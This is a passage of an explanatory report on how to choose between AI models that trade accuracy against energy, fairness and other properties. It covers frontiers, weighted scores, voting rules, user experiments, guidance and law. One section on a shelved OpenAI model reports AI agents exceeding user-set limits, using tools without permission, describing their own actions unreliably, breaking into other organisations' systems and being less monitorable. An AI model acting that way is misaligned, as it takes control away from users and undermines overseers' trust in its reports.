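| Method | What the clinic must supply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List the Pareto frontier | The properties that matter | X, Y and Z all remain |
| Set minimum thresholds | An acceptable level for every property but one | Z, if accuracy must be at least 75% |
| Apply weights | The relative importance of each property, and a scale for each | X or Y, depending on the weights, but never Z |
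| Convert to one unit | A price for each property | X if a point of accuracy is worth more than 0.4 watt-hours, Y if it is worth less |

### Listing the frontier

All three systems are on the frontier, because each gain in accuracy takes more energy. If the clinic tests a fourth system, T, with 76 per cent accuracy and energy use of 6 watt-hours, it can discard T because Z is better on both measures. It can do this without deciding how much each property matters, but it still has three systems to choose from.

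The clinic also needs measurements from its own kind of work. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) describe how the software consultancy EPAM tests models inside small working versions of its applications, such as an agent that moves databases from one system to another. Their software then computes frontiers from the results and shows how many measurements support each claim. In one of their experiments, the same configuration change raised a classification score by 4.6 points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 in another and had no effect in a third. A model could therefore be on the frontier for one application and well below it for another.

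### Setting minimum thresholds

Suppose the clinic requires at least 75 per cent accuracy and then picks the system that uses the least energy. X and Z meet the requirement, and Z uses less energy, so the clinic picks Z. The clinic has to supply only one number, which it may already know from a regulation or from the accuracy of its own staff. Testing more systems cannot make it switch from Z to X or Y, because the rule compares each system's accuracy with a fixed number. It would switch only to a new system that meets the requirement and uses less energy than Z.

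But small changes to the threshold can have large effects. At 79 per cent, the clinic would have to choose X and use almost twice as much energy for the sake of one point. If its accuracy figures have a margin of error of about three points, as those in *Tug of Watts* do, the clinic cannot be sure which side of that threshold Z is on. Accuracy above the threshold also counts for nothing under this rule, so the clinic would have to choose a system with 76 per cent accuracy that uses 5.4 watt-hours over one with 95 per cent that uses 5.5.

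### Why no weighting selects Z

To apply weights, the clinic first rescales each property so that the worst of the three systems gets 0 and the best gets 1:

a = (accuracy − 70) / (90 − 70)

e = (10 − energy) / (10 − 2)

It then chooses a weight w for accuracy and calculates

score = w × a + (1 − w) × e

| System | a | e | Score at w = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
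| Z | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Z beats X only if w is below about 0.48, and it beats Y only if w is above about 0.52. No weight meets both conditions, so Z never ranks first.

If the clinic sent 40 per cent of its questions to X and 60 per cent to Y, its average accuracy would be 78 per cent, the same as Z's, but it would use only 5.2 watt-hours. This mixture would score higher than Z whenever energy has any weight. Its score is an average of X's and Y's scores, so at least one of them must score as high as the mixture, and therefore higher than Z.

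Rejecting Z is a fault only if the clinic can install just one system. The mixture of X and Y is then not a real option, and the weighted score has ruled out a reasonable compromise. If the clinic can split its questions between X and Y, the mixture is a better choice than Z, so rejecting Z is correct. The same condition determined whether a straight line could join two Atari programs.

A clinic can still choose Z using a numerical score if it values some points of accuracy more than others. Suppose it would accept using 0.6 watt-hours for each point up to 78 per cent, but only 0.2 for each point after that. Moving from Y to Z is then worth 4.8 watt-hours and takes 3.5, while moving from Z to X is worth 2.4 and takes 4.5, so Z is the best choice. The utility function of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues allows the value of a point to vary in this way, but the user has to specify how.

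### How an unwanted system changes the winner

At a weight of 0.55 on accuracy, the clinic chooses X. Now suppose that it adds V, which is right 50 per cent of the time and uses 1 watt-hour. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, V is no better than guessing, and nobody at the clinic would choose it. But V becomes the new 0 for accuracy and the new 1 for energy, so all the scores change:

| System | Score without V | Score with V |
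|---|---|---|
| X | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Y | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Z | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| V | – | 0.45 |

Y now wins, although neither X nor Y has changed and the clinic has kept the same weight.

Adding V doubled the range of accuracy from 20 points to 40, so each point contributed half as much to the score. It widened the range of energy only from 8 watt-hours to 9. With the accuracy weight still at 0.55, the value of a point of accuracy fell from about 0.49 watt-hours to about 0.28. X has 20 more points than Y and uses 8 more watt-hours, so it scores higher than Y only if a point is worth more than 0.4 watt-hours, which was true before V was added but not after.

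The clinic can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale before testing anything, or by stating its weight in real units, such as half a watt-hour per point. A 55 per cent weight for accuracy means little without the scales.

### Converting everything into one unit

Most public rankings ignore the resources a model uses. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, argue that leaderboards for language systems treat the cost of using a model as zero, so a model too large for anyone to run could come first. Developers also gain little on a leaderboard from a useful compromise. In the paper's example, a simple baseline scores 78 per cent, a better one 81 and the record holder 92. A small, cheap model scoring 85 per cent might suit many users but would not rank first.

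Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that developers build more efficient models even when leaderboards don't reward efficiency, because people want them. DistilBERT, for example, was 40 per cent smaller and 60 per cent faster than BERT, the model it was derived from, and kept 97 per cent of BERT's language ability. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require figures for size, speed and energy, so that users can decide how much each property matters to them or filter out models that don't meet their needs.

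Users may not know how much weight they give each property, so the paper suggests asking what they would pay for specific improvements, such as cutting a model's delay from 200 to 100 milliseconds with everything else unchanged. Once every property has a price, they are easy to add up.

Suppose the clinic pays 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Switching from Y to X then adds about a quarter of a cent to its electricity bill for every 100 answers, and 20 more of those answers are right. X is the better choice unless a right answer is worth less than about 0.012 cents. Carbon emissions hardly change the result, because at the German grid average given in *Tug of Watts*, 328 grams per kilowatt-hour, the switch adds less than three grams per 100 answers.

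A clinic that still prefers Y must be considering something these prices leave out, such as a limit on its building's power supply. Prices also depend on who pays them. A wealthy hospital may offer more than a poor one for the same reduction in delay, even if it doesn't need the reduction more.

### Dynascore

Benchmark points can serve as the common unit instead of money. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, built a testing platform at Facebook that ran every submitted model on the same hardware and measured performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. It ranked the models by a "Dynascore", whose exchange rates came from the models themselves:

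1. The platform turns each metric into something of which more is better. Memory used, for example, becomes memory saved out of 16 gigabytes.
2. It sorts the models by performance and compares each model with the next one down. For each pair, it divides the difference in the metric by the difference in performance and ignores the sign.
3. It averages these ratios. The result is the exchange rate, called the average marginal rate of substitution (AMRS).
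4. It divides each model's metrics by their exchange rates, which expresses them all in points of performance, and takes a weighted average.

In symbols, if x₁ is the best-performing model, x₂ the next, and so on, then for each metric M

AMRS(M) = average of |M(x_i) − M(x_{i+1})| / |perf(x_i) − perf(x_{i+1})|

Dynascore(x) = Σ_M w_M × M(x) / AMRS(M)

By default, performance gets half the weight and the other metrics share the rest equally. Users can change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

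Among the clinic's systems, Z uses 4.5 watt-hours less than X but is 12 points less accurate, and Y uses 3.5 watt-hours less than Z but is 8 points less accurate. The two ratios, 4.5/12 and 3.5/8, average about 0.41 watt-hours per point, so each watt-hour saved is worth about 2.5 points of accuracy. With equal weights, X scores 45.0, Y 44.8 and Z 44.5.

Adding V reverses the order again. V is 20 points less accurate than Y and uses only one watt-hour less, so its ratio is 1/20. This lowers the average to 0.29 and makes each watt-hour worth about 3.5 points. Y now scores 48.9, Z 46.8 and X 45.0. Including V in the average assumes that people will give up a lot of accuracy to save energy, although nobody wants V. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that scores can change as more models join.

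Ignoring the sign also makes the formula count pairs of models that involve no trade-off. On the platform's test of recognizing positive and negative opinions, RoBERTa scored 73.7 and used 4.1 gigabytes of memory. T5, the next model down, scored 73.2 and used 9.1 gigabytes. RoBERTa was better on both measures, but the formula treats the pair as a trade-off of about 9 gigabytes per point, by far the largest of the six ratios. Based on the published figures, the average is about 2.4 gigabytes per point with this pair and 1.1 without it. Including the pair therefore cuts the value assigned to a saved gigabyte by more than half.

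Ma and colleagues describe the rates as starting points for users to adjust. They had to assume something about pairs like this one to include every model. The rates also reflect what developers have built, which may not match what users want. The clinic can use a rate taken from existing models to see how much energy others have used to gain a point of accuracy, but not to judge whether a point is worth that much energy to its patients.

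Choosing the default weights also required judgement. Ma and colleagues gave performance half the total weight because equal weights would have favoured efficient but useless models. Even so, on the opinion test, the program FastText ranked below a baseline that always gives the same answer, although FastText scored 17 points higher on performance. The baseline gets perfect marks for fairness and robustness because changing a name or adding a typo never changes its answer.

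### Plotting scores against cost

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, reports cost alongside the score and lets readers decide how much extra cost a higher score justifies. It made cost a required part of its reports when it tested OpenAI's o3 model, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The model scored 75.7 per cent on a smaller budget and 87.5 per cent on a much larger one. ARC Prize published both results but used a $10,000 spending limit to decide which could be ranked on its public leaderboard. Only the lower score qualified, and it took first place.

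Later tests keep the same approach. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, with lines connecting each model's results at different levels of reasoning. The lines typically flatten as the model spends longer on each task, so readers can see where extra spending stops helping, which a single score would not show.

Plotting scores against cost can also show that a low score is impressive. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24 per cent of the private tasks at about $0.20 per task. Ordinary people can solve all of these tasks, so 24 per cent indicates poor ability, but few systems could have done as well for so little money.

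Cost in dollars is only a rough guide to the resources used, as are the prices that Gundlach and colleagues collected. ARC Prize calls dollar cost a starting point and expects the industry to find a better measure of efficiency.

### Finding the frontier with fewer comparisons

Arenas such as LMArena compare models by having people vote between pairs of answers. Finding the frontier among dozens of models on mathematics, coding and writing this way can require votes on many pairs for each kind of task. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) proposes a way to find the frontier with fewer votes.

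They assume that each model i has a hidden score θ for each kind of task, and that the probability of i beating j is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

For each kind of task, the method uses each model's average chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. This average puts the models in the same order as the hidden scores would, so the method does not need to estimate those scores. A model that beats three opponents with probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 has an average of 0.6.

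The method collects votes in rounds. After each round, it checks whether any models are clearly on or off the frontier and stops collecting votes to classify those models, though they can still appear as opponents for the others. Close cases take the most votes, because halving the gap between two models roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to tell them apart.

Shan and colleagues tested the method on recorded votes from three arenas. Every method they tried found the right frontier in all 100 trials on each dataset. A version that kept testing every model to the end needed 4 to 17 times as many votes, so most of the saving over that version came from dropping settled models. Another method needed 1.2 to 18 times as many votes. These tests drew repeatedly from old votes and left out ties, so the saving in a live arena might be larger or smaller.

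On the largest dataset, 3 of 35 models were on the frontier across five kinds of task, compared with 5 of 8 across nine kinds on a dataset about web searches. This fits the tendency of frontiers to include a larger share of models as properties are added, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

Shan and colleagues also use a stricter definition of dominance than usual, removing a model only if another is better on every kind of task. If two models tie on mathematics and one is better at coding, both stay, because someone who needs only mathematics has no reason to reject either. These tests do not include cost, so a buyer would still have to weigh it when choosing among the remaining models.

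### How far the other systems fall short

A frontier does not distinguish systems that narrowly miss it from those that fall far short of it, so *Tug of Watts* also rates systems with CIRC, which measures how far each one is from an ideal point with the best value of every property.

Among the medical systems in that study, the rating put the unmodified Qwen3-4B in the same "Strong" group as Llama-3.1-8B. Llama was only slightly better on accuracy and energy, so a user with another reason to prefer Qwen would lose very little by choosing it. The rating also put the most accurate system, the fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, in the "Weak" group because of its energy use. A hospital that cares mainly about accuracy would reasonably disagree. Measuring distance this way implicitly weights the properties.

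On the clinic's rescaled figures, a simple rating by distance from the ideal point selects Z, which no weighting could select. Z is 0.74 away, while X and Y are each 1 away. But the distances depend on the same scales as the weighted scores, so the result changes when V is included. The rating then selects Y, which is 0.51 away, compared with 0.58 for Z.

The clinic can describe how far a system falls short of the frontier, without using any weights, by working out how much the system would have to improve to reach it. T, the system the clinic discarded, is close to the frontier, since it would reach it by using just over half a watt-hour less or by raising its accuracy by just over two percentage points.

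Some evaluations compare whole methods, each of which can produce many models. *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework for Analyzing Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs in Machine Learning Systems* (Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues, 2025) compares medical imaging methods by the frontiers they produce. It measures how close each frontier comes to the best possible results, how widely its options are spread, and how many options it contains. A hospital might prefer a method with slightly worse results if it offers more choices between accuracy and fairness. But one frontier may be closer to the ideal while another is better spread, and the hospital then has to weigh these properties against each other.

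### Arrow's theorem

One way to avoid problems with scales is to use only the order of the systems on each property and ignore the sizes of the differences. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) proposes ranking language systems with election rules instead of the usual average score. Each test or property acts as a voter that ranks the systems.

With X, Y and Z this decides nothing, because accuracy and energy rank them in opposite orders and each system has an average rank of second. With three properties, majority voting can go in circles. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found this case in HELM's results for questions on formal logic:

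| Model | Accuracy | Seconds per answer | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Comparing models by majority vote on accuracy, time and answer length can fail to produce a winner. If shorter times and answers count as better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so each model loses to another by two votes to one. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects they examined. Counting votes also implicitly weights the properties, because the two kinds of efficiency together have twice the influence of accuracy.

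Averaging the ranks avoids cycles but brings back the problem with V. On history questions, GPT-3.5 ranked below Claude 3 Opus until the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the comparison. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude down a place on speed and put GPT-3.5 ahead overall. The researchers found such reversals in 44 subjects.

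In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid every such problem. When there are at least three options and two voters, no rule that uses only rankings can do all of the following:

- produce a consistent overall ranking whatever the voters' rankings are;
- rank one option above another whenever every voter does;
- prevent any single voter from always deciding the result;
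- make the order of two options depend only on how the voters rank those two.

Average ranks fail the last condition, and majority voting fails the first. Arrow's theorem does not cover methods that use the sizes of the differences, such as the clinic's weighted score. If the clinic fixes its scales in advance, V cannot change the order of X and Y. To use a weighted score, the clinic must judge how much energy a gain in accuracy is worth, which rankings alone do not show.

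The theorem also covers every possible combination of rankings, but real properties may follow a pattern. Suppose evaluators can arrange the models in a line, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that each property is best at one point and gets steadily worse on either side. Speed might be best in the smallest model, accuracy in the largest, and a third property in a model in the middle. Majority voting then produces no cycles, and adding a model does not change the order of the others. This pattern held in every subject for about 41 per cent of the combinations of models and properties that Gordienko and colleagues tested.

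### Diverse tests and stable rankings

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how fragile existing rankings are. For seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks, they examined how much the order of the models differed from task to task.

For benchmarks that average scores, researchers considered replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. On average, this keeps the models in the same order on that task but brings their scores closer together, so the task has less influence on the overall average. They then searched for the combination of such replacements that would change the overall ranking most. It could reverse the order of 54 per cent of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks ranked the models very differently, and 12 per cent on SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly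 agreed.

Disagreement and instability had a correlation of 0.96 across these benchmarks, though the charts also include artificial extremes that may have strengthened the pattern. For the benchmarks that combine ranks, the researchers added weaker models instead. The correlation there was 0.61, and on more than half of them at least one leading model could move halfway or more through the top group.

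These figures are worst cases from a deliberate search. Making nearly all the answers to a task random also comes close to removing the task, which many people would call a relevant change. When the search had to keep at least half of the original answers, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13 per cent, but one model could still move almost halfway through the table.

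It is hard to make an overall ranking both informative and insensitive to the choice of weights. If every task ranks the models in the same order, changing the weights cannot alter the result, but the extra tasks add little information about which model is better. Tasks that disagree reveal real differences between the models, but they also make the overall order depend on the chosen weights. This sensitivity to the weights is a reason to publish the separate scores rather than drop the tasks that disagree.

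### Values that may not fit one scale

All these methods assume that the clinic could in principle say how much extra energy use a given gain in accuracy is worth. Some philosophers doubt that this is always possible, even for someone with perfect information. Ruth Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good.

Her argument relies on small improvements. Suppose the clinic's director has compared X and Y carefully and finds neither better. If they were exactly equal, any improvement to X would make it the better system. But when the supplier cuts X's energy use from 10 watt-hours to 9.9, the director still has no preference. X and Y cannot have been equal, so no single number for each system can describe how the director values them. The comparison is harder when the properties are less alike, such as patients' privacy and the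 number of illnesses detected. The director may also doubt the numbers, since, as Fazelpour points out, a formal measure may not capture the value behind it.

An economist might infer the clinic's weights from what it buys. If it buys X instead of Y, it has acted as though a point of accuracy were worth at least 0.4 watt-hours. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest using this method, called revealed preference, to estimate what users want from the models they adopt, but note that companies seldom publish usage figures and that people often choose without full information. For example, if the clinic never saw the energy figures, its choice doesn't show how it values energy.

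The reply also needs an assumption about the form of the weights. If the clinic buys Z, no fixed exchange rate can explain the choice. A value curve like the one described earlier can explain it. But an analyst with enough freedom in choosing the curve can explain any single purchase, and the explanation then predicts little about the next one. If X and Y are on a par, the director might choose X this year and Y the next without having changed her mind or made a mistake.

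The director may still be able to say whether a point of accuracy is worth more or less than 0.4 watt-hours, which is easier than saying exactly what it is worth. Evaluators can help by publishing the range of exchange rates over which each system is the better choice. A buyer whose own rate is clearly inside one range can then choose without knowing that rate exactly.

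## Evidence on whether explicit evaluation changes decisions

Publishing a frontier or a range of exchange rates makes a difference only if someone with the power to choose sees it and chooses differently. Developers can run any test on their own models, including models they never release. Buyers see prices, published scores and the results of tests they can afford. Regulators can demand documents but rarely pick the system a hospital or bank will use. Defendants, patients and job applicants are affected by the choice but often don't know which system a court, hospital or employer has chosen.

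Direct evidence is limited. Most of it comes from members of the public who were paid a small fee to make hypothetical choices online, and very little comes from the engineers, purchasing managers and officials who make the real decisions.

### Choosing with the trade-off on display

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, used ProPublica's court records to train a family of models that predict whether defendants will reoffend. They then built an interactive display that let people move along the frontier between prediction errors and unequal treatment. They measured unequal treatment as

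disparity = max(|FP₁ − FP₀|, |FN₁ − FN₀|)

where FP₁ and FP₀ are the numbers of false positives in two groups of defendants, and FN₁ and FN₀ are the numbers of false negatives. On the frontier for race, cutting the disparity from 158 to 21 raised the number of errors from 1,253 to 1,651. That is about 2.9 extra errors for each unit of disparity removed.

The analysis covered 286 online participants. One group used a display that showed defendants as coloured dots, another used a plain-text version, and a third had no display. Everyone answered two questions about the trade-offs. The group without a display got 36.7 per cent right, compared with 55.8 per cent for the dots and 65.6 per cent for the text, though the difference between the two displays could be due to chance. All three groups rated their own understanding about equally highly, so people without a display may not realise that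 they understand the trade-offs less well.

The participants with a display then chose a model. About 22 per cent chose the one with the least disparity, 17 per cent chose the one with the fewest errors, and the rest chose one in between. The group without a display never chose a model, so the experiment shows that a display improves understanding, but not that it changes the choice. None of the participants were designers, despite the paper's title, though Yu and colleagues did interview six experts on criminal justice. One said the interface could make the trade-off clear but "cannot help with the normative questions".

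Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, tested whether showing energy grades changes which chatbot people choose. They asked 365 people in Britain to choose between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. For 173 of them, the screen also showed an energy grade like those on European household appliances, an F for the five-star chatbot and a B for the three-star one. Of the people who saw no grades, 4.7 per cent chose the three-star chatbot, compared with 39.3 per cent of those who saw them.

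This is good evidence that revealing a trade-off can change a choice, at least when little depends on the choice. The participants spent about ten minutes on the study and had no work of their own at stake. The grades also gave no amounts, so participants couldn't tell how much energy they would save by giving up stars, and some may simply have been put off by an F.

Both chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, but people who chose the efficient one gave it a median satisfaction rating of 5.33, while those who chose the other gave it 6.00. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people who expect a worse chatbot have a worse experience. However, the participants picked their own chatbots, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Random assignment would have settled this. If expectation is the cause, a display that warns of a worse chatbot can itself make people's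 experience worse.

Information can also reach people after they have chosen a model, when it can inform their decision whether to ask another question. In *GPTFootprint*, Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025) built a side panel for ChatGPT that converts the energy and water a conversation uses into hours of light from a bulb and cups of water.

### How the wording and the format matter

Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, had 1,326 people choose between two investment models in each of 48 rounds. One model treated men and women alike, and the other was biased but had a higher average return. In one round, the fair model returned 50 per cent to everyone, while the biased one returned 40 per cent to men and 80 per cent to women. People chose the fair model 49.8 per cent of the time when they read the returns as text, and 34.8 per cent of the time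 when they saw the same returns as bar charts. Gaba and colleagues suggest that written numbers make it easier to work out the gap between men and women, while a chart draws the eye to the tallest bar.

Their second experiment, which had 410 participants, eight wordings and four styles of chart but fewer sets of returns, did not confirm this. People chose the fair model slightly more often with charts (42.7 per cent) than with text (41.0 per cent), so the evidence is too weak to tell designers that text leads people to choose fairer models. In a further experiment, people tended to avoid a model labelled as biased even when it was the fairer of the two, which suggests that a plain label can influence people's choices more than the figures beside it.

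The options people are offered also matter. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Between 68 and 80 per cent favoured accuracy over fairness, depending on the scenario. But at one extreme, the hiring system strongly favoured brunettes and was otherwise correct, and at the other it favoured nobody and gave applicants a "highly incorrect" chance of being hired. Rodolfa and colleagues found that fairer selection reduced accuracy by almost nothing in several real programmes, and people offered that trade-off might well choose differently.

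Preferences between fairness and privacy depended on the setting. In the hiring scenario, 76 per cent put fairness ahead of preventing employees from finding out whose sensitive data had trained the system. In the mortgage scenario, 60 per cent put privacy first. The sensitive information was a criminal record in one case and membership of a minority group in the other, so people may have been responding to the kind of data as much as to the kind of decision. Many participants also didn't treat the properties as separate. One said that results that are in any way incorrect are "unfair all around", so a chart plotting accuracy against fairness would not match how that person thinks about either.

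A conjoint experiment can estimate how people trade one property against another from many small choices. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), each person chooses eight times between two hiring systems that differ in up to six ways, including how many qualified applicants they wrongly reject, whether they explain their decisions and whether a human has the final say. The researchers vary these features at random so they can estimate how much each one changes a system's chance of being chosen. If giving a human the final say raised that chance as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent, participants would on average value the two changes equally. Real applicants seldom get to choose the system, so these estimates would affect hiring only if employers took them into account.

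### Guidance and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes much the same view as the expert whom Yu and colleagues interviewed. According to *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks, analyses can reveal a trade-off and its size, "but they do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". The answer depends on the values at stake, and NIST wants organisations to reach it openly, justify it and consult a broad range of people.

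NIST sets no weights or minimum levels, so two organisations could follow the guidance, study the same frontier and deploy very different systems. One line in the chapter does hint at a rule, because it describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics. Taken literally, this would mean

trustworthiness = min(safety, privacy, fairness, …)

and an organisation should always improve whichever property is worst. But the chapter also states that some characteristics matter more than others in a given situation, which this formula ignores. NIST is now revising the framework.

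Article 53 and Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act require providers of general-purpose models to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Klesel and Messer cite Articles 40(2) and 95(2) instead, but those deal with technical standards and voluntary codes of conduct.

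Providers must give the documentation containing these energy figures to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, but they don't have to publish it or show it to customers. The experiment with energy grades suggests that users might act on the figures, but the law requires providers to share them only with officials, who don't choose the model.

### A threshold and a shelved model

Large developers have written safety frameworks, which set out in advance the conditions for training or releasing a model. These frameworks typically turn a trade-off into a threshold. Some thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. Others set a minimum standard of behavior that a model must meet before release.

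Suppose a company requires its agents to stay within their instructions in at least 95 of 100 test tasks. The current model completes 70 tasks and stays within its instructions in 97. A new model completes 80 and stays within them in 93. Under the threshold, the company keeps the current model, but with a weighted score it would release the new one unless it weighted staying within instructions more than 2.5 times as heavily as completing tasks. With a threshold, the company doesn't have to argue about that weight in the week of a launch. But whoever chose 95 has already decided how much capability the company will give up, and the company can still change the threshold.

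In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at complex tasks and less prone to stop before finishing a job, but worse at staying within the limits users had set and less reliable when describing what it had done. It sometimes used outside tools without asking permission, even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

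The two behaviours could conflict because an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle will finish more jobs, but some obstacles are there to stop it. The previous release, GPT-6 Astra, is evidence that this conflict is not inevitable. OpenAI had tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and that the more capable GPT-6 Astra had not done so at all. OpenAI described the fault in GPT-6.1 as a regression and planned to look for its cause.

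Outsiders could verify very little of this. GPT-6.1 performed worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* pointed out that the original *Wall Street Journal* report did not name them. The press accounts give neither the scores nor the passing threshold. Much more information is available about models that OpenAI releases. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users and monitorability, and on evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the firm Apollo Research. Outsiders can also test a released model themselves, which they cannot do with an unreleased one.

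The decision is still the clearest case here of a developer measuring a loss and acting on it. Without the tests, OpenAI might have learned of the problem from its customers. It is hard to tell how much the tests influenced the decision, because OpenAI was already under scrutiny after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. A measured loss also does not always stop a release. Earlier the same month, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though its own tests had found the model less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

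The delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and described it as its most capable model for complex professional projects. If the new version also stays within its limits, OpenAI gave up less than two months of extra capability and whatever income that would have brought. The article covers the model's performance and cost but includes no results on the two faults that had held back GPT-6.1.

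### Publishing results in detail

When a developer publishes only an average score, it limits which trade-offs others can look for. To address this, Burnell and colleagues proposed in *Rethink Reporting of Evaluation Results in AI* (*Science*, 2023) that researchers break down performance by the problem features that affect it and publish the result for every test question.

Suppose a system reads 90 per cent of scans correctly. It might manage 98 per cent of the common cases, which make up four-fifths of the test, but only 58 per cent of the rare ones (0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90). A hospital that treats mostly rare cases needs the 58 per cent figure. With the result for each scan, it could calculate the system's accuracy for its own mix of patients, or check whether the errors fall mainly on one group, even if the developer had never considered the question. Individual results would also let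 outsiders test claimed correlations between properties without running every model again.

These proposals concern test results, so they would not supply the resource figures whose absence kept voice assistants off the frontier in the 2022 case studies. Those figures depend on what companies disclose about how they build and run their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores this disclosure out of 100. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and companies.

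Companies were most secretive about training data, computation and what happens after release. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that all 13 companies shared little or nothing about their models' environmental or social effects. This makes it hard for buyers to compare the leading models on energy use.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures disclosure, not whether anyone uses the information, but one of its findings suggests that buyers have some influence. On questions about how companies build their models, the four that sell mainly to other businesses earned on average about five times as many points as the other nine. Business customers may insist on answers that consumers never ask for. But with only four such companies, one of them IBM, the gap could have other causes.

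### Objections to more reporting

Some developers object that every added property needs a test, staff to run it and computing time, which burdens small companies most. The objection is weaker for information developers already have. A company that rents chips knows roughly how much computation it has bought, and anyone who runs a benchmark has the result for each question. Careful tests of fairness or deception take far more work, so it would be reasonable to require them only where the result could change a decision.

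The objection that disclosure reveals commercial secrets is harder to answer. Rivals can use a training energy figure to estimate how much computation a model took. Published test questions can also leak into training data, which spoils the test. Developers can give sensitive figures to a regulator or auditor in confidence, and testers can publish each question's type and result without the question itself. These measures solve part of the problem, but neither helps a customer who wants to know how much energy a model uses. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the Index's list and stay in business, though IBM may have less to lose than a company whose main asset is a leading model.

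Others worry about false precision. The panel that Graves and colleagues built includes an "Eco Score" from 0 to 100, and a user might take the difference between 61 and 64 seriously even though the underlying estimates are too rough to support it. Any weighted score has the same problem. A broad grade avoids it but gives too little detail, since the difference between a B and an F could be 5 watt-hours or 500. Publishing a range in ordinary units would be more honest than either, but people might ignore it because it is less striking.

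The more a display influences users, the more reason developers have to manipulate it. In the energy-grade experiment, the grades moved about a third of users from one chatbot to the other. A company could respond by making its model more efficient, or by having it give unusually short answers in the official test. Independent testers can make such manipulation harder by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. They also need to test a model in the form that customers use, because a grade earned at low reasoning effort is a poor guide to the same model's energy use at high effort.

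The last objection is that better information for the person who chooses may not help the people harmed by the choice. Gaba and colleagues found that people chose differently for themselves than for a client, and that many chose the model that suited them even with the figures in front of them. When the biased model favoured their own gender, people chose the fair one 21.7 per cent of the time for themselves and 38.3 per cent of the time for a client. When it was biased against their gender, they chose the fair one 59.0 per cent of the time for themselves and 50.1 per cent for a client.

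NIST's answer is to consult the people affected, and researchers have begun to build tools for this. The prototype in *I think this is fair* (2025) lets people choose which features of a decision matter to them and which definition of fairness should apply to each. Their preferences still have to be combined. Participants in the study by Yu and colleagues chose models all along the frontier, so any single model would have disappointed many of them. Yu and colleagues suggest voting or negotiation. Even then, a company can consult people and still deploy the system it already preferred, unless a law or contract prevents it.

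### When competitors see the same trade-off

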